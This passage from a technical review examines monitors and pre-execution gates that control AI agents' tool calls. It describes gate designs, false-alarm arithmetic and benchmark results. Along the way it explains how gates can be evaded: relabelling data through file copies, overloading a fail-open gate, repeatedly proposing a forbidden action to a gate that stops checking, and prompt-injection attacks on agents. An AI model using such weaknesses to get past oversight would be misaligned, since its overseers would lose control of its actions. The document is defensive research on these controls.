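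The alarms are still useful for deciding what to review, since 575 runs picked at random would contain only about six failures. But at ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 96 hours, or 72 minutes per failure found.

These rates are close to measured ones. At the setting where Advani's classifier found 72% of false successes, it also flagged about 5% of real successes. Half of its flags were correct because false successes were fairly common in the data. If false successes made up 1% of runs, only about 12% of its flags would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that, at a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of their best detector's alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be if 1% failed.

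Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real much more than finding the remaining failures does. If the detector in the example found all 100 failures, 17% of its alarms would be real. If it still found 80 but raised false alarms on only 0.5% of good runs, 62% of its alarms would be real.

Small tests cannot show that a false-alarm rate is this low. Mohammadi points out that zero false alarms in 100 correct runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If the rate were 3.6% and 1% of runs had faults, fewer than one in five of the step-by-step judge's alarms would be real.

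### Detecting a failure and acting in time

Huang and colleagues count an alarm as an early warning if it comes before the run ends. If an agent pays a refund to the wrong person at step 8, a monitor raises an alarm at step 13, and the run ends at step 20, the alarm counts as an early warning even though it came five steps after the payment.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of language models that start to repeat themselves, uses a stricter definition that counts an alarm as a warning only if it comes before the failure begins, and as a detection otherwise. For agents that can make payments or send email, the most useful reference point would be the first irreversible action. None of the agent studies here reports how many alarms came before that action, so they cannot show how much harm a monitor would prevent.

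The experiments show that late detection is often enough to correct a failed run. Dubey rolled flagged runs back to an earlier step and reran them with a message naming the check that had failed. This corrected 45% of 55 wrong runs, compared with 16% for trying again without the message or rollback. It worked because the rollback came before the agent delivered its answer, and it would not have undone a payment the agent had already made.

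False alarms also do more harm when a monitor interrupts runs automatically. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a robot simulation by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues in which, even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, the harm from unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit once the false alarm rate passed about 2% to 3%. A real monitor with a false alarm rate of 7.25% did worse than never intervening. The break-even point for an office agent will differ, because it depends on how common failures are and how disruptive an interruption is, but a detector that is good enough to sort runs for review may not be good enough to stop them.

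How often a company has to act before the harm occurs depends on its tasks. In 89% of Naagarajan and Streif's 596 failures, the agent had given up. Staff who noticed those failures later could still finish the job, and a gate would have had no harmful action to block. But in 87% of GPT-4.1's failed telecom runs on tau2-bench, the agent passed a point after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Staff can use an alarm after that point to find what needs repair, but only an earlier check or warning could have kept the original task achievable.

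## Working designs: where the check sits and how it decides

Code can stop a payment only if it holds the tool call while deciding whether to allow it. An alarm raised five steps later is too late. Several research groups and vendors have now built software that holds calls this way. Their systems show that checking each action before it runs is feasible and can be fast, but working software alone doesn't show how much harm the checks prevent.

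### One email through the gate

Suppose the report agent read customer records at step 2 and now, at step 40, proposes to email the report to the company's auditor. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the gate's work as a cycle. The gate keeps a state s, which contains the facts that matter to the rules. A function Δ gives the state that would follow from a tool call t, and a policy Π labels each state "Allow" or "Block":

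s′ = Δ(s, t), and the call runs only if Π(s′) = Allow

For the email, the cycle could go like this:

1. The gate intercepts the `send_email` call before the email server receives it, and reads the recipient, text and attachments from the request.
2. It looks up the stored state. The highest sensitivity of any data in the run is 3 out of 4, and nobody has approved an outside email.
3. It projects the result: data of sensitivity 3 would have gone outside the company without approval.
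4. It evaluates the company's rules, which let the auditor have customer data only if a person approves.
5. It allows the email, blocks it, rewrites it or asks a person. Here it asks.
6. It records the decision and, if the email goes out, replaces the old state with the new one.

If the gate blocks the call, it discards the projected state and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

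The gate could also rewrite the email by removing the customer table. But the agent has to learn about the change, or its next message may refer the auditor to a table that isn't there. Rewriting is probably safest for small restrictions, such as hiding one column of a query result.

Sometimes the gate allows a call but never learns whether the action went through, for example because the email server stops responding. For emails and payments, it is safer to count the action as completed until someone confirms otherwise.

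The record should let an auditor work out later why the gate decided as it did. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called AgenticRei, which logs the rule that matched and a fingerprint of the policy files that identifies the version in force. It also logs the names of the attributes it used, but not their values, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full would require the request data as well. However, storing that data makes the audit log another copy of the customer records.

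### What the gate remembers

Three running values, updated at each step, are enough for the email rule and a limit on the length of runs:

| Point in the run | Highest sensitivity read | Approval on file | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fetching competitors' prices | 0 | none | 1 |
| After querying customer records | 3 | none | 2 |
| After drafting the report | 3 | none | 39 |
| After a person approves the email | 3 | this email to the auditor | 39 |
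| After the email goes out | 3 | none | 40 |

After each query, the sensitivity becomes the higher of its old value and that of the data returned. The approval has to name the exact email. If the gate stored only "approved: yes", the agent could get approval to email a table to the auditor and then use it to send the same table to a supplier.

The single sensitivity value never falls during a run, so after step 2 even an outside email about a lunch reservation counts as sensitive. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by storing separate labels for the agent's context and for each file. Reading a file raises the context's label to at least that of the file. Copying a file passes its label to the copy but leaves the context's label unchanged, because the contents do not enter the context. An agent could therefore move the customer table to a secure folder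 and still send ordinary email.

Labels on files also help when an agent has memory. If the report agent saves customer details to memory on Monday and starts a new run on Tuesday, a per-run value resets to 0, but a label on the saved record remains, provided the gate keeps labels between runs.

Other rules need counts and totals over time. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a policy language from AWS whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. A rule can check whether something happened within a period, how many times it happened, how many different values (such as recipients) appeared, or what the amounts add up to.

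Simultaneous payments can exceed a cap on transfers if the rule adds up only completed transfers. In the announcement's example, an agent issues three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000, and such a rule lets all three through. A rule that adds up requests instead denies the third. However, a requested transfer that later fails would presumably still use up part of the allowance, which could cause a false block.

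The history itself therefore needs protection, since a gate that applies its rules correctly to a false history can still make the wrong decision. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's documentation requires trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between different customers' histories.

### Writing the rule

In plain pseudocode, the company's email rule might be:

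```
when the agent proposes send_email(recipients, text, attachments):
    if every recipient is inside the company:          allow
    if highest_sensitivity is 0 or 1:                  allow
    if any outside recipient is not cleared
       for customer data:                              block
    if a person has approved exactly this email:       allow
    otherwise:                                         ask a person
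```

The first line that applies determines the outcome. A press release passes if the run has used only public material, an email to the supplier fails, and the email to the auditor goes to a person for review.

AgentSpec, a research language for agent rules, uses a similar form. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) summarises an AgentSpec rule as a trigger, conditions and an enforcement mechanism. In the email rule, those are the "when" line, the "if" lines and the words on the right. Such rules are easy to read one at a time, but with fifty of them, the company also has to know what happens when two conflict over the same call.

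With Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed, the gate denies any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it, whatever their order. Cedar also excludes loops and stored state. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that these restrictions let a program analyse the rules mathematically. In one example, a rule permits refunds under $100 for "gold" customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The analysis shows that the second rule cancels the first. In another example, an editor adds a condition to an exception that blocks discounts on limited editions. The analysis shows that this change loosens the rule, though it appears to tighten it, so a discount on 73 limited-edition items would now go through.

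Such checks find contradictions and unintended changes, but they cannot show whether a consistent rule is the one the company wanted. If someone types a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule is still consistent.

Since Cedar keeps no state, the software around it has to supply the highest sensitivity and the approval with each request. Dogwood does this internally by calculating a value from the history and passing it to Cedar as an ordinary field. As a result, the mathematical analysis does not work on rules about history. Cedar also returns only "allow" or "deny", so the software around it has to turn some denials into requests for approval.

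Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, is another common choice. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes companies that place Rego rules where the agent calls its tools, log every decision and send high-impact actions to a person. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, warns that newcomers may find Rego complex and suggests starting with simple rules in YAML, a plain text format for settings, then moving to Cedar when the company needs formal verification.

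Joshi and colleagues argue that languages like Rego and Cedar cover only part of what companies need, because some rules impose a duty on whoever performs a permitted action. AgenticRei therefore has four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which waive an obligation. In their main example, a payments agent may make a high-value payment only with the treasury's approval. It must then file a report with the US authority on financial crime within 15 days, unless the recipient is exempt from reporting.

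Under this policy, AgenticRei's gate stops the payment until the treasury approves, but the system only monitors the duty to report. It registers the duty, reminds the agent and escalates if the deadline passes. This follows from the formal theory, since no gate can prevent a missed deadline. For the same reason, AWS's plan to give Dogwood rules about what must eventually happen cannot make those rules enforceable before an irreversible action. If ordinary code can perform the duty, a company can do better by having the gate send the notice before it releases the action.

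The paper also claims that a simpler language cannot express some of its exceptions, such as letting an agent with a credential from the compliance office override a ban on exporting regulated data. This seems too strong, because a Cedar rule can forbid the export "unless" the agent has that credential and reach the same decision. AgenticRei's advantage is that it represents the priority of one rule over another as a separate, named object, so a company can control who changes it.

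The payments policy also shows how easily a careful author can write the wrong rule. As printed, it denies any action it does not permit, and it permits payments only with treasury approval. The agent therefore cannot make even a small payment on its own, which was presumably unintended.

### Facts the gate can trust

A rule can reach the wrong decision if the facts it uses are wrong. AWS distinguishes between facts in a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and the inputs of a tool call, which the model writes. One of its sample rules uses both, allowing a discount only if the token shows "platinum" status and the model enters an order of at least 50 items. The gate can refuse the discount on an order of 40, but it cannot detect the error if the model enters 50 instead.

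Another sample rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it also takes the order date from the tool's inputs. An agent that misreads the date could get a late refund through. The gate can prevent this by looking up the date in the order database.

Other facts come from detectors that are sometimes wrong. Solko-Breslin and colleagues show that setting a threshold for each detector, such as 50%, and treating anything below it as safe can mislead. In one example, an agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A detector estimates a 45% chance that the first contains confidential company information and a 25% chance that the second does. Both estimates are below the threshold, but the probability that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%, if the two are independent. It could be as low as 45% if the second is confidential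 only when the first is, and as high as 70% if they are never both confidential.

Their gate calculates an upper limit that holds however the errors are related, and compares only that limit with the threshold. Here it would block the call. Unlike Kaptein and colleagues' combined score, the method doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it can overestimate the risk of long histories. For twenty messages, each with a 5% chance of error, the upper limit is 100%, so the gate would block the call unless it had more information about how the errors are related. The limit also depends on error rates measured in advance. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot raise those rates, and they leave testing that assumption to others.

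### Typed tools and shell commands

A typed tool has named inputs of known kinds, so when the report agent calls `send_email`, the gate can read the recipient from a field. Many agents, especially those that write software, instead use a shell, which runs any command the agent enters. A shell command can start a program that opens files and contacts other computers, and the command's text may not show this.

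Sistla and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, illustrate the problem with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site. It then overwrites the report with a confidential inventory of the company's servers and uploads the file again. A check should allow the first command and deny the third, but the two are identical, so a check that reads only the command has to treat them the same way.

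Their system, Tether, runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds any network request at a proxy, a program that relays traffic. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or a connection. From these it infers a sequence of simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks each against rules like this one:

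```
on upload(source, destination):
    if label(source) is Public: allow, otherwise deny
```

The copy gives the report the inventory's label, "Sensitive", so the same upload now fails. If the rules permit everything, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network request. Otherwise it discards both.

The same rule works if the agent copies the inventory through several temporary files, because the label follows every copy. Sistla and colleagues argue that a language such as Dogwood has a list of past events but no labels on files, so a rule has to reconstruct the chain of copies and can do so only for a fixed number of them. They add that OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, checks each action without any history. Theirs is a competing project, but the limitation follows from the designs they describe.

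Tether can only approximate some data flows. If a script reads file A and later writes file B, Tether treats B as containing data from A, because system calls do not show what the script did in between. This rule avoids missed leaks but causes false blocks. For example, a text search through all folders opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets. Tether also cannot analyze the meaning of what an agent writes. If an agent adds harmful code to a program it has permission to edit, the files and connections all look normal.

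The rules were also hard to write. The policy for Tether's tests has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted folders and sites. A language model proposed rules, and the researchers revised them against benchmark runs until the rules no longer blocked too much harmless work. The researchers also proved mathematically that the policy meets seven conditions in runs of any length. One condition is that secret data never enter the agent's context. The proofs cover the simple actions, but not whether Tether infers those actions correctly from the system calls, which has to be tested.

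A company with typed tools avoids much of this work, but a tool with one field that accepts any database query has the same problem as a shell. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a compromise for agents that need scripts. The agents write them in a small language with no built-in access to the computer, and every operation on the system, such as reading a log file, has to pass a Cedar rule. Each operation is then easy to check, although a rule about a sequence of operations would still need stored history.

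### Where the check sits

James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force set out the classical requirements for such a check. It describes a "reference monitor" that checks every relevant access, cannot be altered by the program it controls, and is small enough to test thoroughly. Papers on agents usually assume the first two conditions, which a company has to ensure in its own systems. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor or change its policy.

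The check can sit inside the agent program. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system, Agentao, in which the model proposes calls and the surrounding application has to authorise their execution. Depending on the permission mode, a call may run at once or wait for the user's confirmation. There, the check has full information about the call and the run, but a fault in the program may affect both the check and the agent. Jin and colleagues state that Agentao provides no formal safety guarantee, and claim only that it makes agents easier to govern and inspect.

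A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. It receives complete tool calls, and one set of rules can cover many agents. AWS states that enforcement applies only to tool traffic routed through the gateway.

A check at the operating system level, such as Tether's, covers what programs do regardless of how the agent started them. But file accesses and network connections carry little business meaning, so at this level a refund to the right customer looks almost the same as one to the wrong customer.

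| Placement | What the check can use | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Tool, inputs and history of the run | The program leaving the check intact |
| At a gateway | Tool, inputs and verified identity | All relevant calls going through the gateway |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and connections | A correct translation into meaningful actions |

Toyoda and colleagues tested real controls in different positions and found that where a control sits affects what share of an agent's actions it can check.

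It makes sense to put checks in more than one place when an agent has powerful tools. The gateway can apply the business rules, while the operating system limits which programs and connections the agent can use. Giving only the gateway the passwords for the email server and the payment system also helps, because those systems then reject any call that bypasses it.

### What vendors claim

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announces an open-source package that attaches to common software for building agents. Its policy engine checks every action before it runs and accepts rules in YAML, Rego or Cedar. Other parts handle identity, approval by several people, and an emergency stop. According to Microsoft, 99% of decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

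That speed is plausible for comparing a few fields with a few rules, but it is too fast to include a language model judging an email or a person approving it. The paper on AgenticRei, an academic prototype, reports preliminary measurements of less than 10 milliseconds per decision, most of it spent on communication between programs. A model usually takes much longer to write the tool call, so speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle to rules in code.

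Microsoft also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list by OWASP, a non-profit for software security, with "deterministic" enforcement. But by Microsoft's own account, some of this enforcement relies on judgment. For example, the toolkit uses a classifier that judges intent to guard against hijacking of the agent's goal, and classifiers make mistakes even when they always give the same answer to the same input. The announcement also mentions more than 9,500 tests, which can show that the code does what its developers intended, but not how many harmful actions it stops.

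Microsoft says the policy engine is easy to run in many copies because it is stateless. A company that wants the email rule would therefore have to supply the run's history from somewhere else. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* states that the toolkit enforces its rules in software around the agent rather than in the operating system. The project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate programs from each other. The toolkit is still in public preview.

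AWS sells its gate as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents. By AWS's account, a gateway with a policy attached blocks every tool call unless a rule permits it. The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always deny, which may keep the agent from wasting steps on refused calls. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and a language model drafts it in Cedar, a policy language, for automatic checking.

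Dogwood is less mature. AgentCore already supported it when it came out in August 2026, but InfoQ reports that the free version was meant for exploring and testing, and that AWS advised against using it for authorization in production. AWS has since announced a "Local Engine" for Dogwood.

### When the gate fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the policy engine or take too long to respond. When that happens, a gate that fails open lets actions go ahead unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks them.

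AgenticRei fails closed, meaning it denies an action if there is a software error, a timeout or a missing rule. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the check fails on 0.1% of them. Those ten calls are probably mostly legitimate and harmless, but failing closed blocks them all, while failing open lets them all run unchecked. Failing open may be reasonable for reading a public web page. For a payment, a delay usually does much less harm than sending money to the wrong person.

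The averages are misleading if failures happen at the same time. An hour-long outage would stop every agent behind a gate that fails closed, and staff would be under pressure to switch the gate off. Failing open has a worse problem, because anyone who can overload the gate can disable it. A sensible arrangement is to choose between the two for each tool, and to fail closed wherever an action is hard to reverse.

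The gate should also log each payment before releasing it, and correct the entry later if the payment fails. If it releases a payment first and crashes before adding it to the day's total, the next check will use a total that is too low.

### Asking a person

Human reviewers can decide the calls that rules cannot settle, but reviewing every call would take too many people. Suppose a company has 500 agents that each make 20 calls a day, and each call takes two minutes to review. Reviewing all 10,000 calls would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 people working eight-hour days on nothing else.

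Review quality would probably suffer too. Each reviewer would decide 240 requests a day, so if one request in 1,000 were harmful, they would see one about every four working days. Clicking "approve" could easily become a habit, and AWS mentions approval fatigue as a reason not to make human review the main control.

If rules in code settled 95% of the requests, the remaining 500 would take about 17 hours of work, or two people. Requiring two approvals for each, an option in Microsoft's toolkit, would double that. The saving is only worthwhile if the rules send the right 5% to the reviewers. Emails of sensitive data to a cleared recipient are good candidates, because they are hard to take back and whether they are justified depends on their purpose, which no field records.

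Two minutes may also be too short if the reviewer has to reconstruct what the agent did. For the auditor's email, the request should show the recipient, the attachment and that the table came from customer records at step 2. The gate already has the recipient and the attachment, but it can show where the table came from only if it stored the data's source along with its sensitivity.

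## Enforcement experiments: what changes when actions are checked first

When a gate refuses an action, the agent has to do something else. In experiments that compared the same agent with and without a gate, the strict gates stopped every action their rules forbade. The effect on completed tasks ranged from a clear gain to an almost total loss. It depended mainly on whether the tools already refused forbidden actions and on whether the rules left the agent free to do its work.

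### Four gates for an airline agent

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline tasks of tau2-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent to book, change or cancel flights. Some of the airline's tools accept any well-formed request. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that the reservation exists. The rules about which tickets a customer may cancel are in a policy document that the agent is told to follow. If the agent breaks these rules, the tool still cancels the ticket and returns no error. In 78% of the failures observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

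The researchers put four gates between the agent and its tools:

- One blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown make the reservation eligible.
- One blocks baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags against the policy.
- One blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- One blocks changes to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

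Each gate is a short piece of Python code that reads the proposed call and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates use no language model and change nothing. If a gate crashes, the call goes through.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, attempted each of 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without. It succeeded in 74 of 250 runs (29.6%) without the gates and 105 (42.0%) with them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 21 percentage points. A repetition with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

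Blocking forbidden actions can raise the success rate because the benchmark scores the final database, and a forbidden cancellation makes that database incorrect. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the reservation in the database, so the false information doesn't affect the result of the check. Across several setups with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with the gates passed all 16 runs of this task, while agents without them passed at most one in 16.

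Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something at least once. Success on these tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. But 6 of the 31 additional successes came from tasks where no gate blocked anything, so those 6 must be due to chance.

### One precise gate and one bad one

Reddy and colleagues checked how often the gates were right by comparing each block with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counted as false if the reference solution performs the blocked action. They also removed each gate in turn from a set of five, including a candidate they later dropped.

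| Gate | Blocks | False blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 40 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic-economy rules (left out later) | 18 | 3 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 points |

Of the baggage gate's 42 blocks, 40 were false. Like the other gates, it is deterministic, so it would make the same mistake every time, and a company that looked only at the overall gain would have kept it. Across all five gates, 63 of 320 blocks (20%) were false. The paper does not report how many permitted changes the gates let through, so nobody can calculate what share of permitted changes they blocked.

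The true figures may be somewhat worse, because a block counts as correct whenever the reference solution omits the blocked action, even if the policy permits that action.

The cancellation gate probably accounted for most of the benefit, since it made 161 of the 257 correct blocks and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to it, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points, while the full set of four gates raised success by 12. The drop should have been much larger if their conclusion were right. Runs vary so much in this experiment that changes of a few points are probably not reliable in either direction.

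### Newer models and stricter tools

The same four gates raised the success rate of GPT-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is weaker because it comes from a single experiment with only five runs of each task per condition. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the real gain could be close to zero.

The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as direct proof that the newer model still attempts forbidden changes. It probably does, but some of the blocked calls may have been allowed under the rules, since the set still included the baggage gate. On three tasks where gates blocked something, GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates than without them.

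Two control experiments suggest that gates do little to raise success rates when the tools themselves reject bad calls. In tau2-bench's retail tasks, the tools refuse many forbidden requests and return an error. On eight of these tasks, 40 of 64 runs succeeded without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be chance. A mistake in one gate also blocked some corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. In BFCL, a benchmark of function calls, bad calls generally return an error. The gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

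The gates therefore helped mainly where tools accepted forbidden requests. A company that can build a rule into the tool itself may not need a gate, unless the rule depends on what the agent did with other tools.

The reported gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks chosen because they often lead to violations, success rose by 30 points instead of 12. A vendor who demonstrated a gate on such tasks would make it look more than twice as useful.

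Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Stronger wording would not have helped against the customer who lied, because the agent had the facts wrong, but it might have prevented some of the other violations.

### No violations of the rules as written

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its 45 rules cover 43 tools in the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau2-bench. Some rules depend on history, such as one that requires the agent to check an order's status before changing the order. The researchers proved that the program deciding on each call always applies the rules according to their formal meaning. If a fact needed for the decision is missing, LeanGuard denies the call.

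Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once per condition. Without LeanGuard, the models executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not establish afterwards whether customers had consented. With LeanGuard, the models executed no forbidden calls.

This zero follows from the design. LeanGuard only runs calls that its rules allow, and the same rules determine what counts as a violation. A gate with a single useless rule would also score zero on that rule. The result still confirms that no forbidden call got around the gate in these runs.

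Sankar and colleagues also compared LeanGuard with two other systems, ToolSafe and Progent. Forbidden calls took effect in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% without any protection. But this comparison also counts violations of LeanGuard's rules, so neither system could have done better than LeanGuard.

A fairer test is whether the agents followed the benchmark's full policy, including the parts that LeanGuard does not cover. A language model that judged this flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs in which LeanGuard explained its denials. The researchers audited the 88 flagged runs in the second group and found three sources of disagreement:

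- The judge was sometimes wrong. For example, it objected to 18 activations of roaming although the records showed that the line was abroad.
- Some agents broke requirements that the Lean rules did not include, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.
- LeanGuard sometimes received a false fact. Another model played the part of the confirmation screen, and in one case the approval it recorded left out the customer's payment limit.

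The proofs cannot detect missing requirements or false facts. "No violations" therefore means only that no executed call broke the 45 rules, given the facts the gate received.

LeanGuard also stopped many calls that would probably have done no damage. With explanations switched on, it stopped 719 calls in 1,390 runs, compared with 33 forbidden changes found without LeanGuard. Repeated attempts and missing consent explain part of the difference. Across both versions of LeanGuard, nearly a third of the stopped calls were attempts to use tools on the customer's phone, which the agent cannot operate.

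### Attacks that a gate stops and tasks it stops with them

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard against prompt injection on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. For indirect attacks, where the malicious instruction is in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

In this test, however, the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything. Their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In finance and legal work, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed no legitimate tasks either. A company could get much of this protection by removing the agent's write permission.

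The telecom part is more informative because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 75%. This shows that LeanGuard need not interfere with reading data, but it doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate good changes from bad ones.

Even in the read-only test, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data in any of them. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a misstated bill or a manipulated diagnosis, and a gate on tool calls doesn't check replies.

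*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop indirect attacks while leaving the agent able to act. Before deployment, a language model proposes rules based on tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and past failures. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of facts under which the rules would break a basic security condition. People review the rules before use. At runtime, a language model labels some facts, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text, and fixed rules decide whether the tool call may run.

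The researchers tested ActGov with four agent models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds while doing them. Averaged over the four models, attack success fell from 4.9% to zero on AgentDojo and from 7.0% to 0.6% on AgentDyn. Success on tasks without an attack also fell, from 81% to 70% on AgentDojo and from 64% to 58% on AgentDyn.

Few attacks succeeded even without protection, so ActGov had little to prevent. In AgentDyn's attacked runs, it lowered the attack success rate by 6.4 percentage points on average, but it also lowered the share of runs in which the agent finished the user's task by 10.8 points. That is worthwhile only if the attacks would have done serious harm, such as emptying a bank account, rather than something minor like adding an unwanted calendar entry.

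Zhang and colleagues say that ActGov significantly outperforms existing defences. This is clearly true for task completion on AgentDyn, where two of those defences, CaMeL and ACE, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The claim is less convincing on AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks when there was no attack and let 0.8% of attacks succeed, while ActGov completed 75.5% of tasks and let no attacks succeed.

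### Gates that depend on judgment

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that combines code with a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into code and yes/no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks facts in the records, and the decision model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the details. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5%. If the proposal fails, the agent gets feedback and can revise it.

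After two revisions, JevAct lets the next proposal through without checking it. An agent that keeps proposing a forbidden action can therefore carry it out, so JevAct does not enforce its rules in the strict sense.

Averaged over four agent models, success on a single attempt rose from 66% to 72% in the airline tasks and from 53% to 76% in telecom. The larger gain in telecom probably comes mostly from a second check rather than from blocking forbidden actions. When the agent is about to give up, this check looks for required troubleshooting steps and sends the agent back if any are left. The gain disappeared when another model played the customer. The share of tasks completed in all three runs then changed by −1.8 points, with a confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4.

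In a test on 260 labelled airline calls, JevAct's decision model wrongly flagged only 2 of 159 correct calls, but it caught only 32 of 101 incorrect ones. Even a perfect model could not have caught 42 of the incorrect calls by answering these questions, because they broke no policy and were wrong only for that customer. One example would be booking a permitted flight on the wrong day. The code checks would have to catch those calls.

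The paper also includes a control that the other studies lack, in which the researchers sent back every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. If agents benefit just from a second attempt, this should help as much as a real check. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per airline task, success was 50% both without checks and with this control, 68% with the code alone, and 72% with the full system. Ordinary code therefore seems to account for most of the gain with this agent. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, a second attempt on every change, or on randomly chosen ones, helped as much as the full system. Without such a control, a study cannot show that the gate's decisions caused a rise in success.

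Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead applied their gate to recorded runs, so no agent could react to a block or finish a task. They generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted a block as correct if an exact calculation of the worst-case risk would also have blocked the action. With three risk limits, their faster method missed none of the actions that the exact calculation would block, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. It could not miss any, because they proved that it never underestimates the worst-case risk.

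The researchers call these two measures "security" and "utility". "Utility" here means the share of blocks that were correct, not the share of tasks an agent completed, so it doesn't measure usefulness in the same sense as the other experiments. The test does show a weakness of setting separate thresholds for each detector, since a gate that used them with a risk limit of 50% missed about 30% of the risky actions in one set of shell commands.

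### Whether enforcement makes agents less useful

Each row of this table uses different tasks or models, so only the two figures joined by an arrow are directly comparable. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Test | Violations or attacks | Completed tasks | False blocks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | – | 29.6% → 42.0% | 20% of blocks | – |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | – | 61.2% → 71.6% | – | – |
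| Sankar and colleagues, tau2-bench | at least 33 calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% | – | – |
| Sankar and colleagues, read-only agents | 57.9% → 5.9% (direct attacks) | 53.1% → 12.5% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDojo | 4.9% → 0% (attacks) | 81% → 70% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentDyn | 7.0% → 0.6% (attacks) | 64% → 58% | – | – |
| *Think Before You Act*, airline | – | 66% → 72% | 1.3% of correct calls (decision model only) | 2.7 s (decision model only) |
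| *Think Before You Act*, telecom | – | 53% → 76% | – | – |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues, recorded runs | not comparable: no live agent | not comparable: no live agent | 0–2% of blocks, judged by calculation | 0.2–0.3 s |

The two main figures for false blocks have different denominators. Reddy and colleagues report that 20% of blocks were wrong, while the decision model in *Think Before You Act* flagged 1.3% of correct calls.

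Enforcement made agents more useful in the airline tasks, where a forbidden change caused the run to fail. It reduced usefulness most when rules forbade actions the tasks required, as with the read-only agents.

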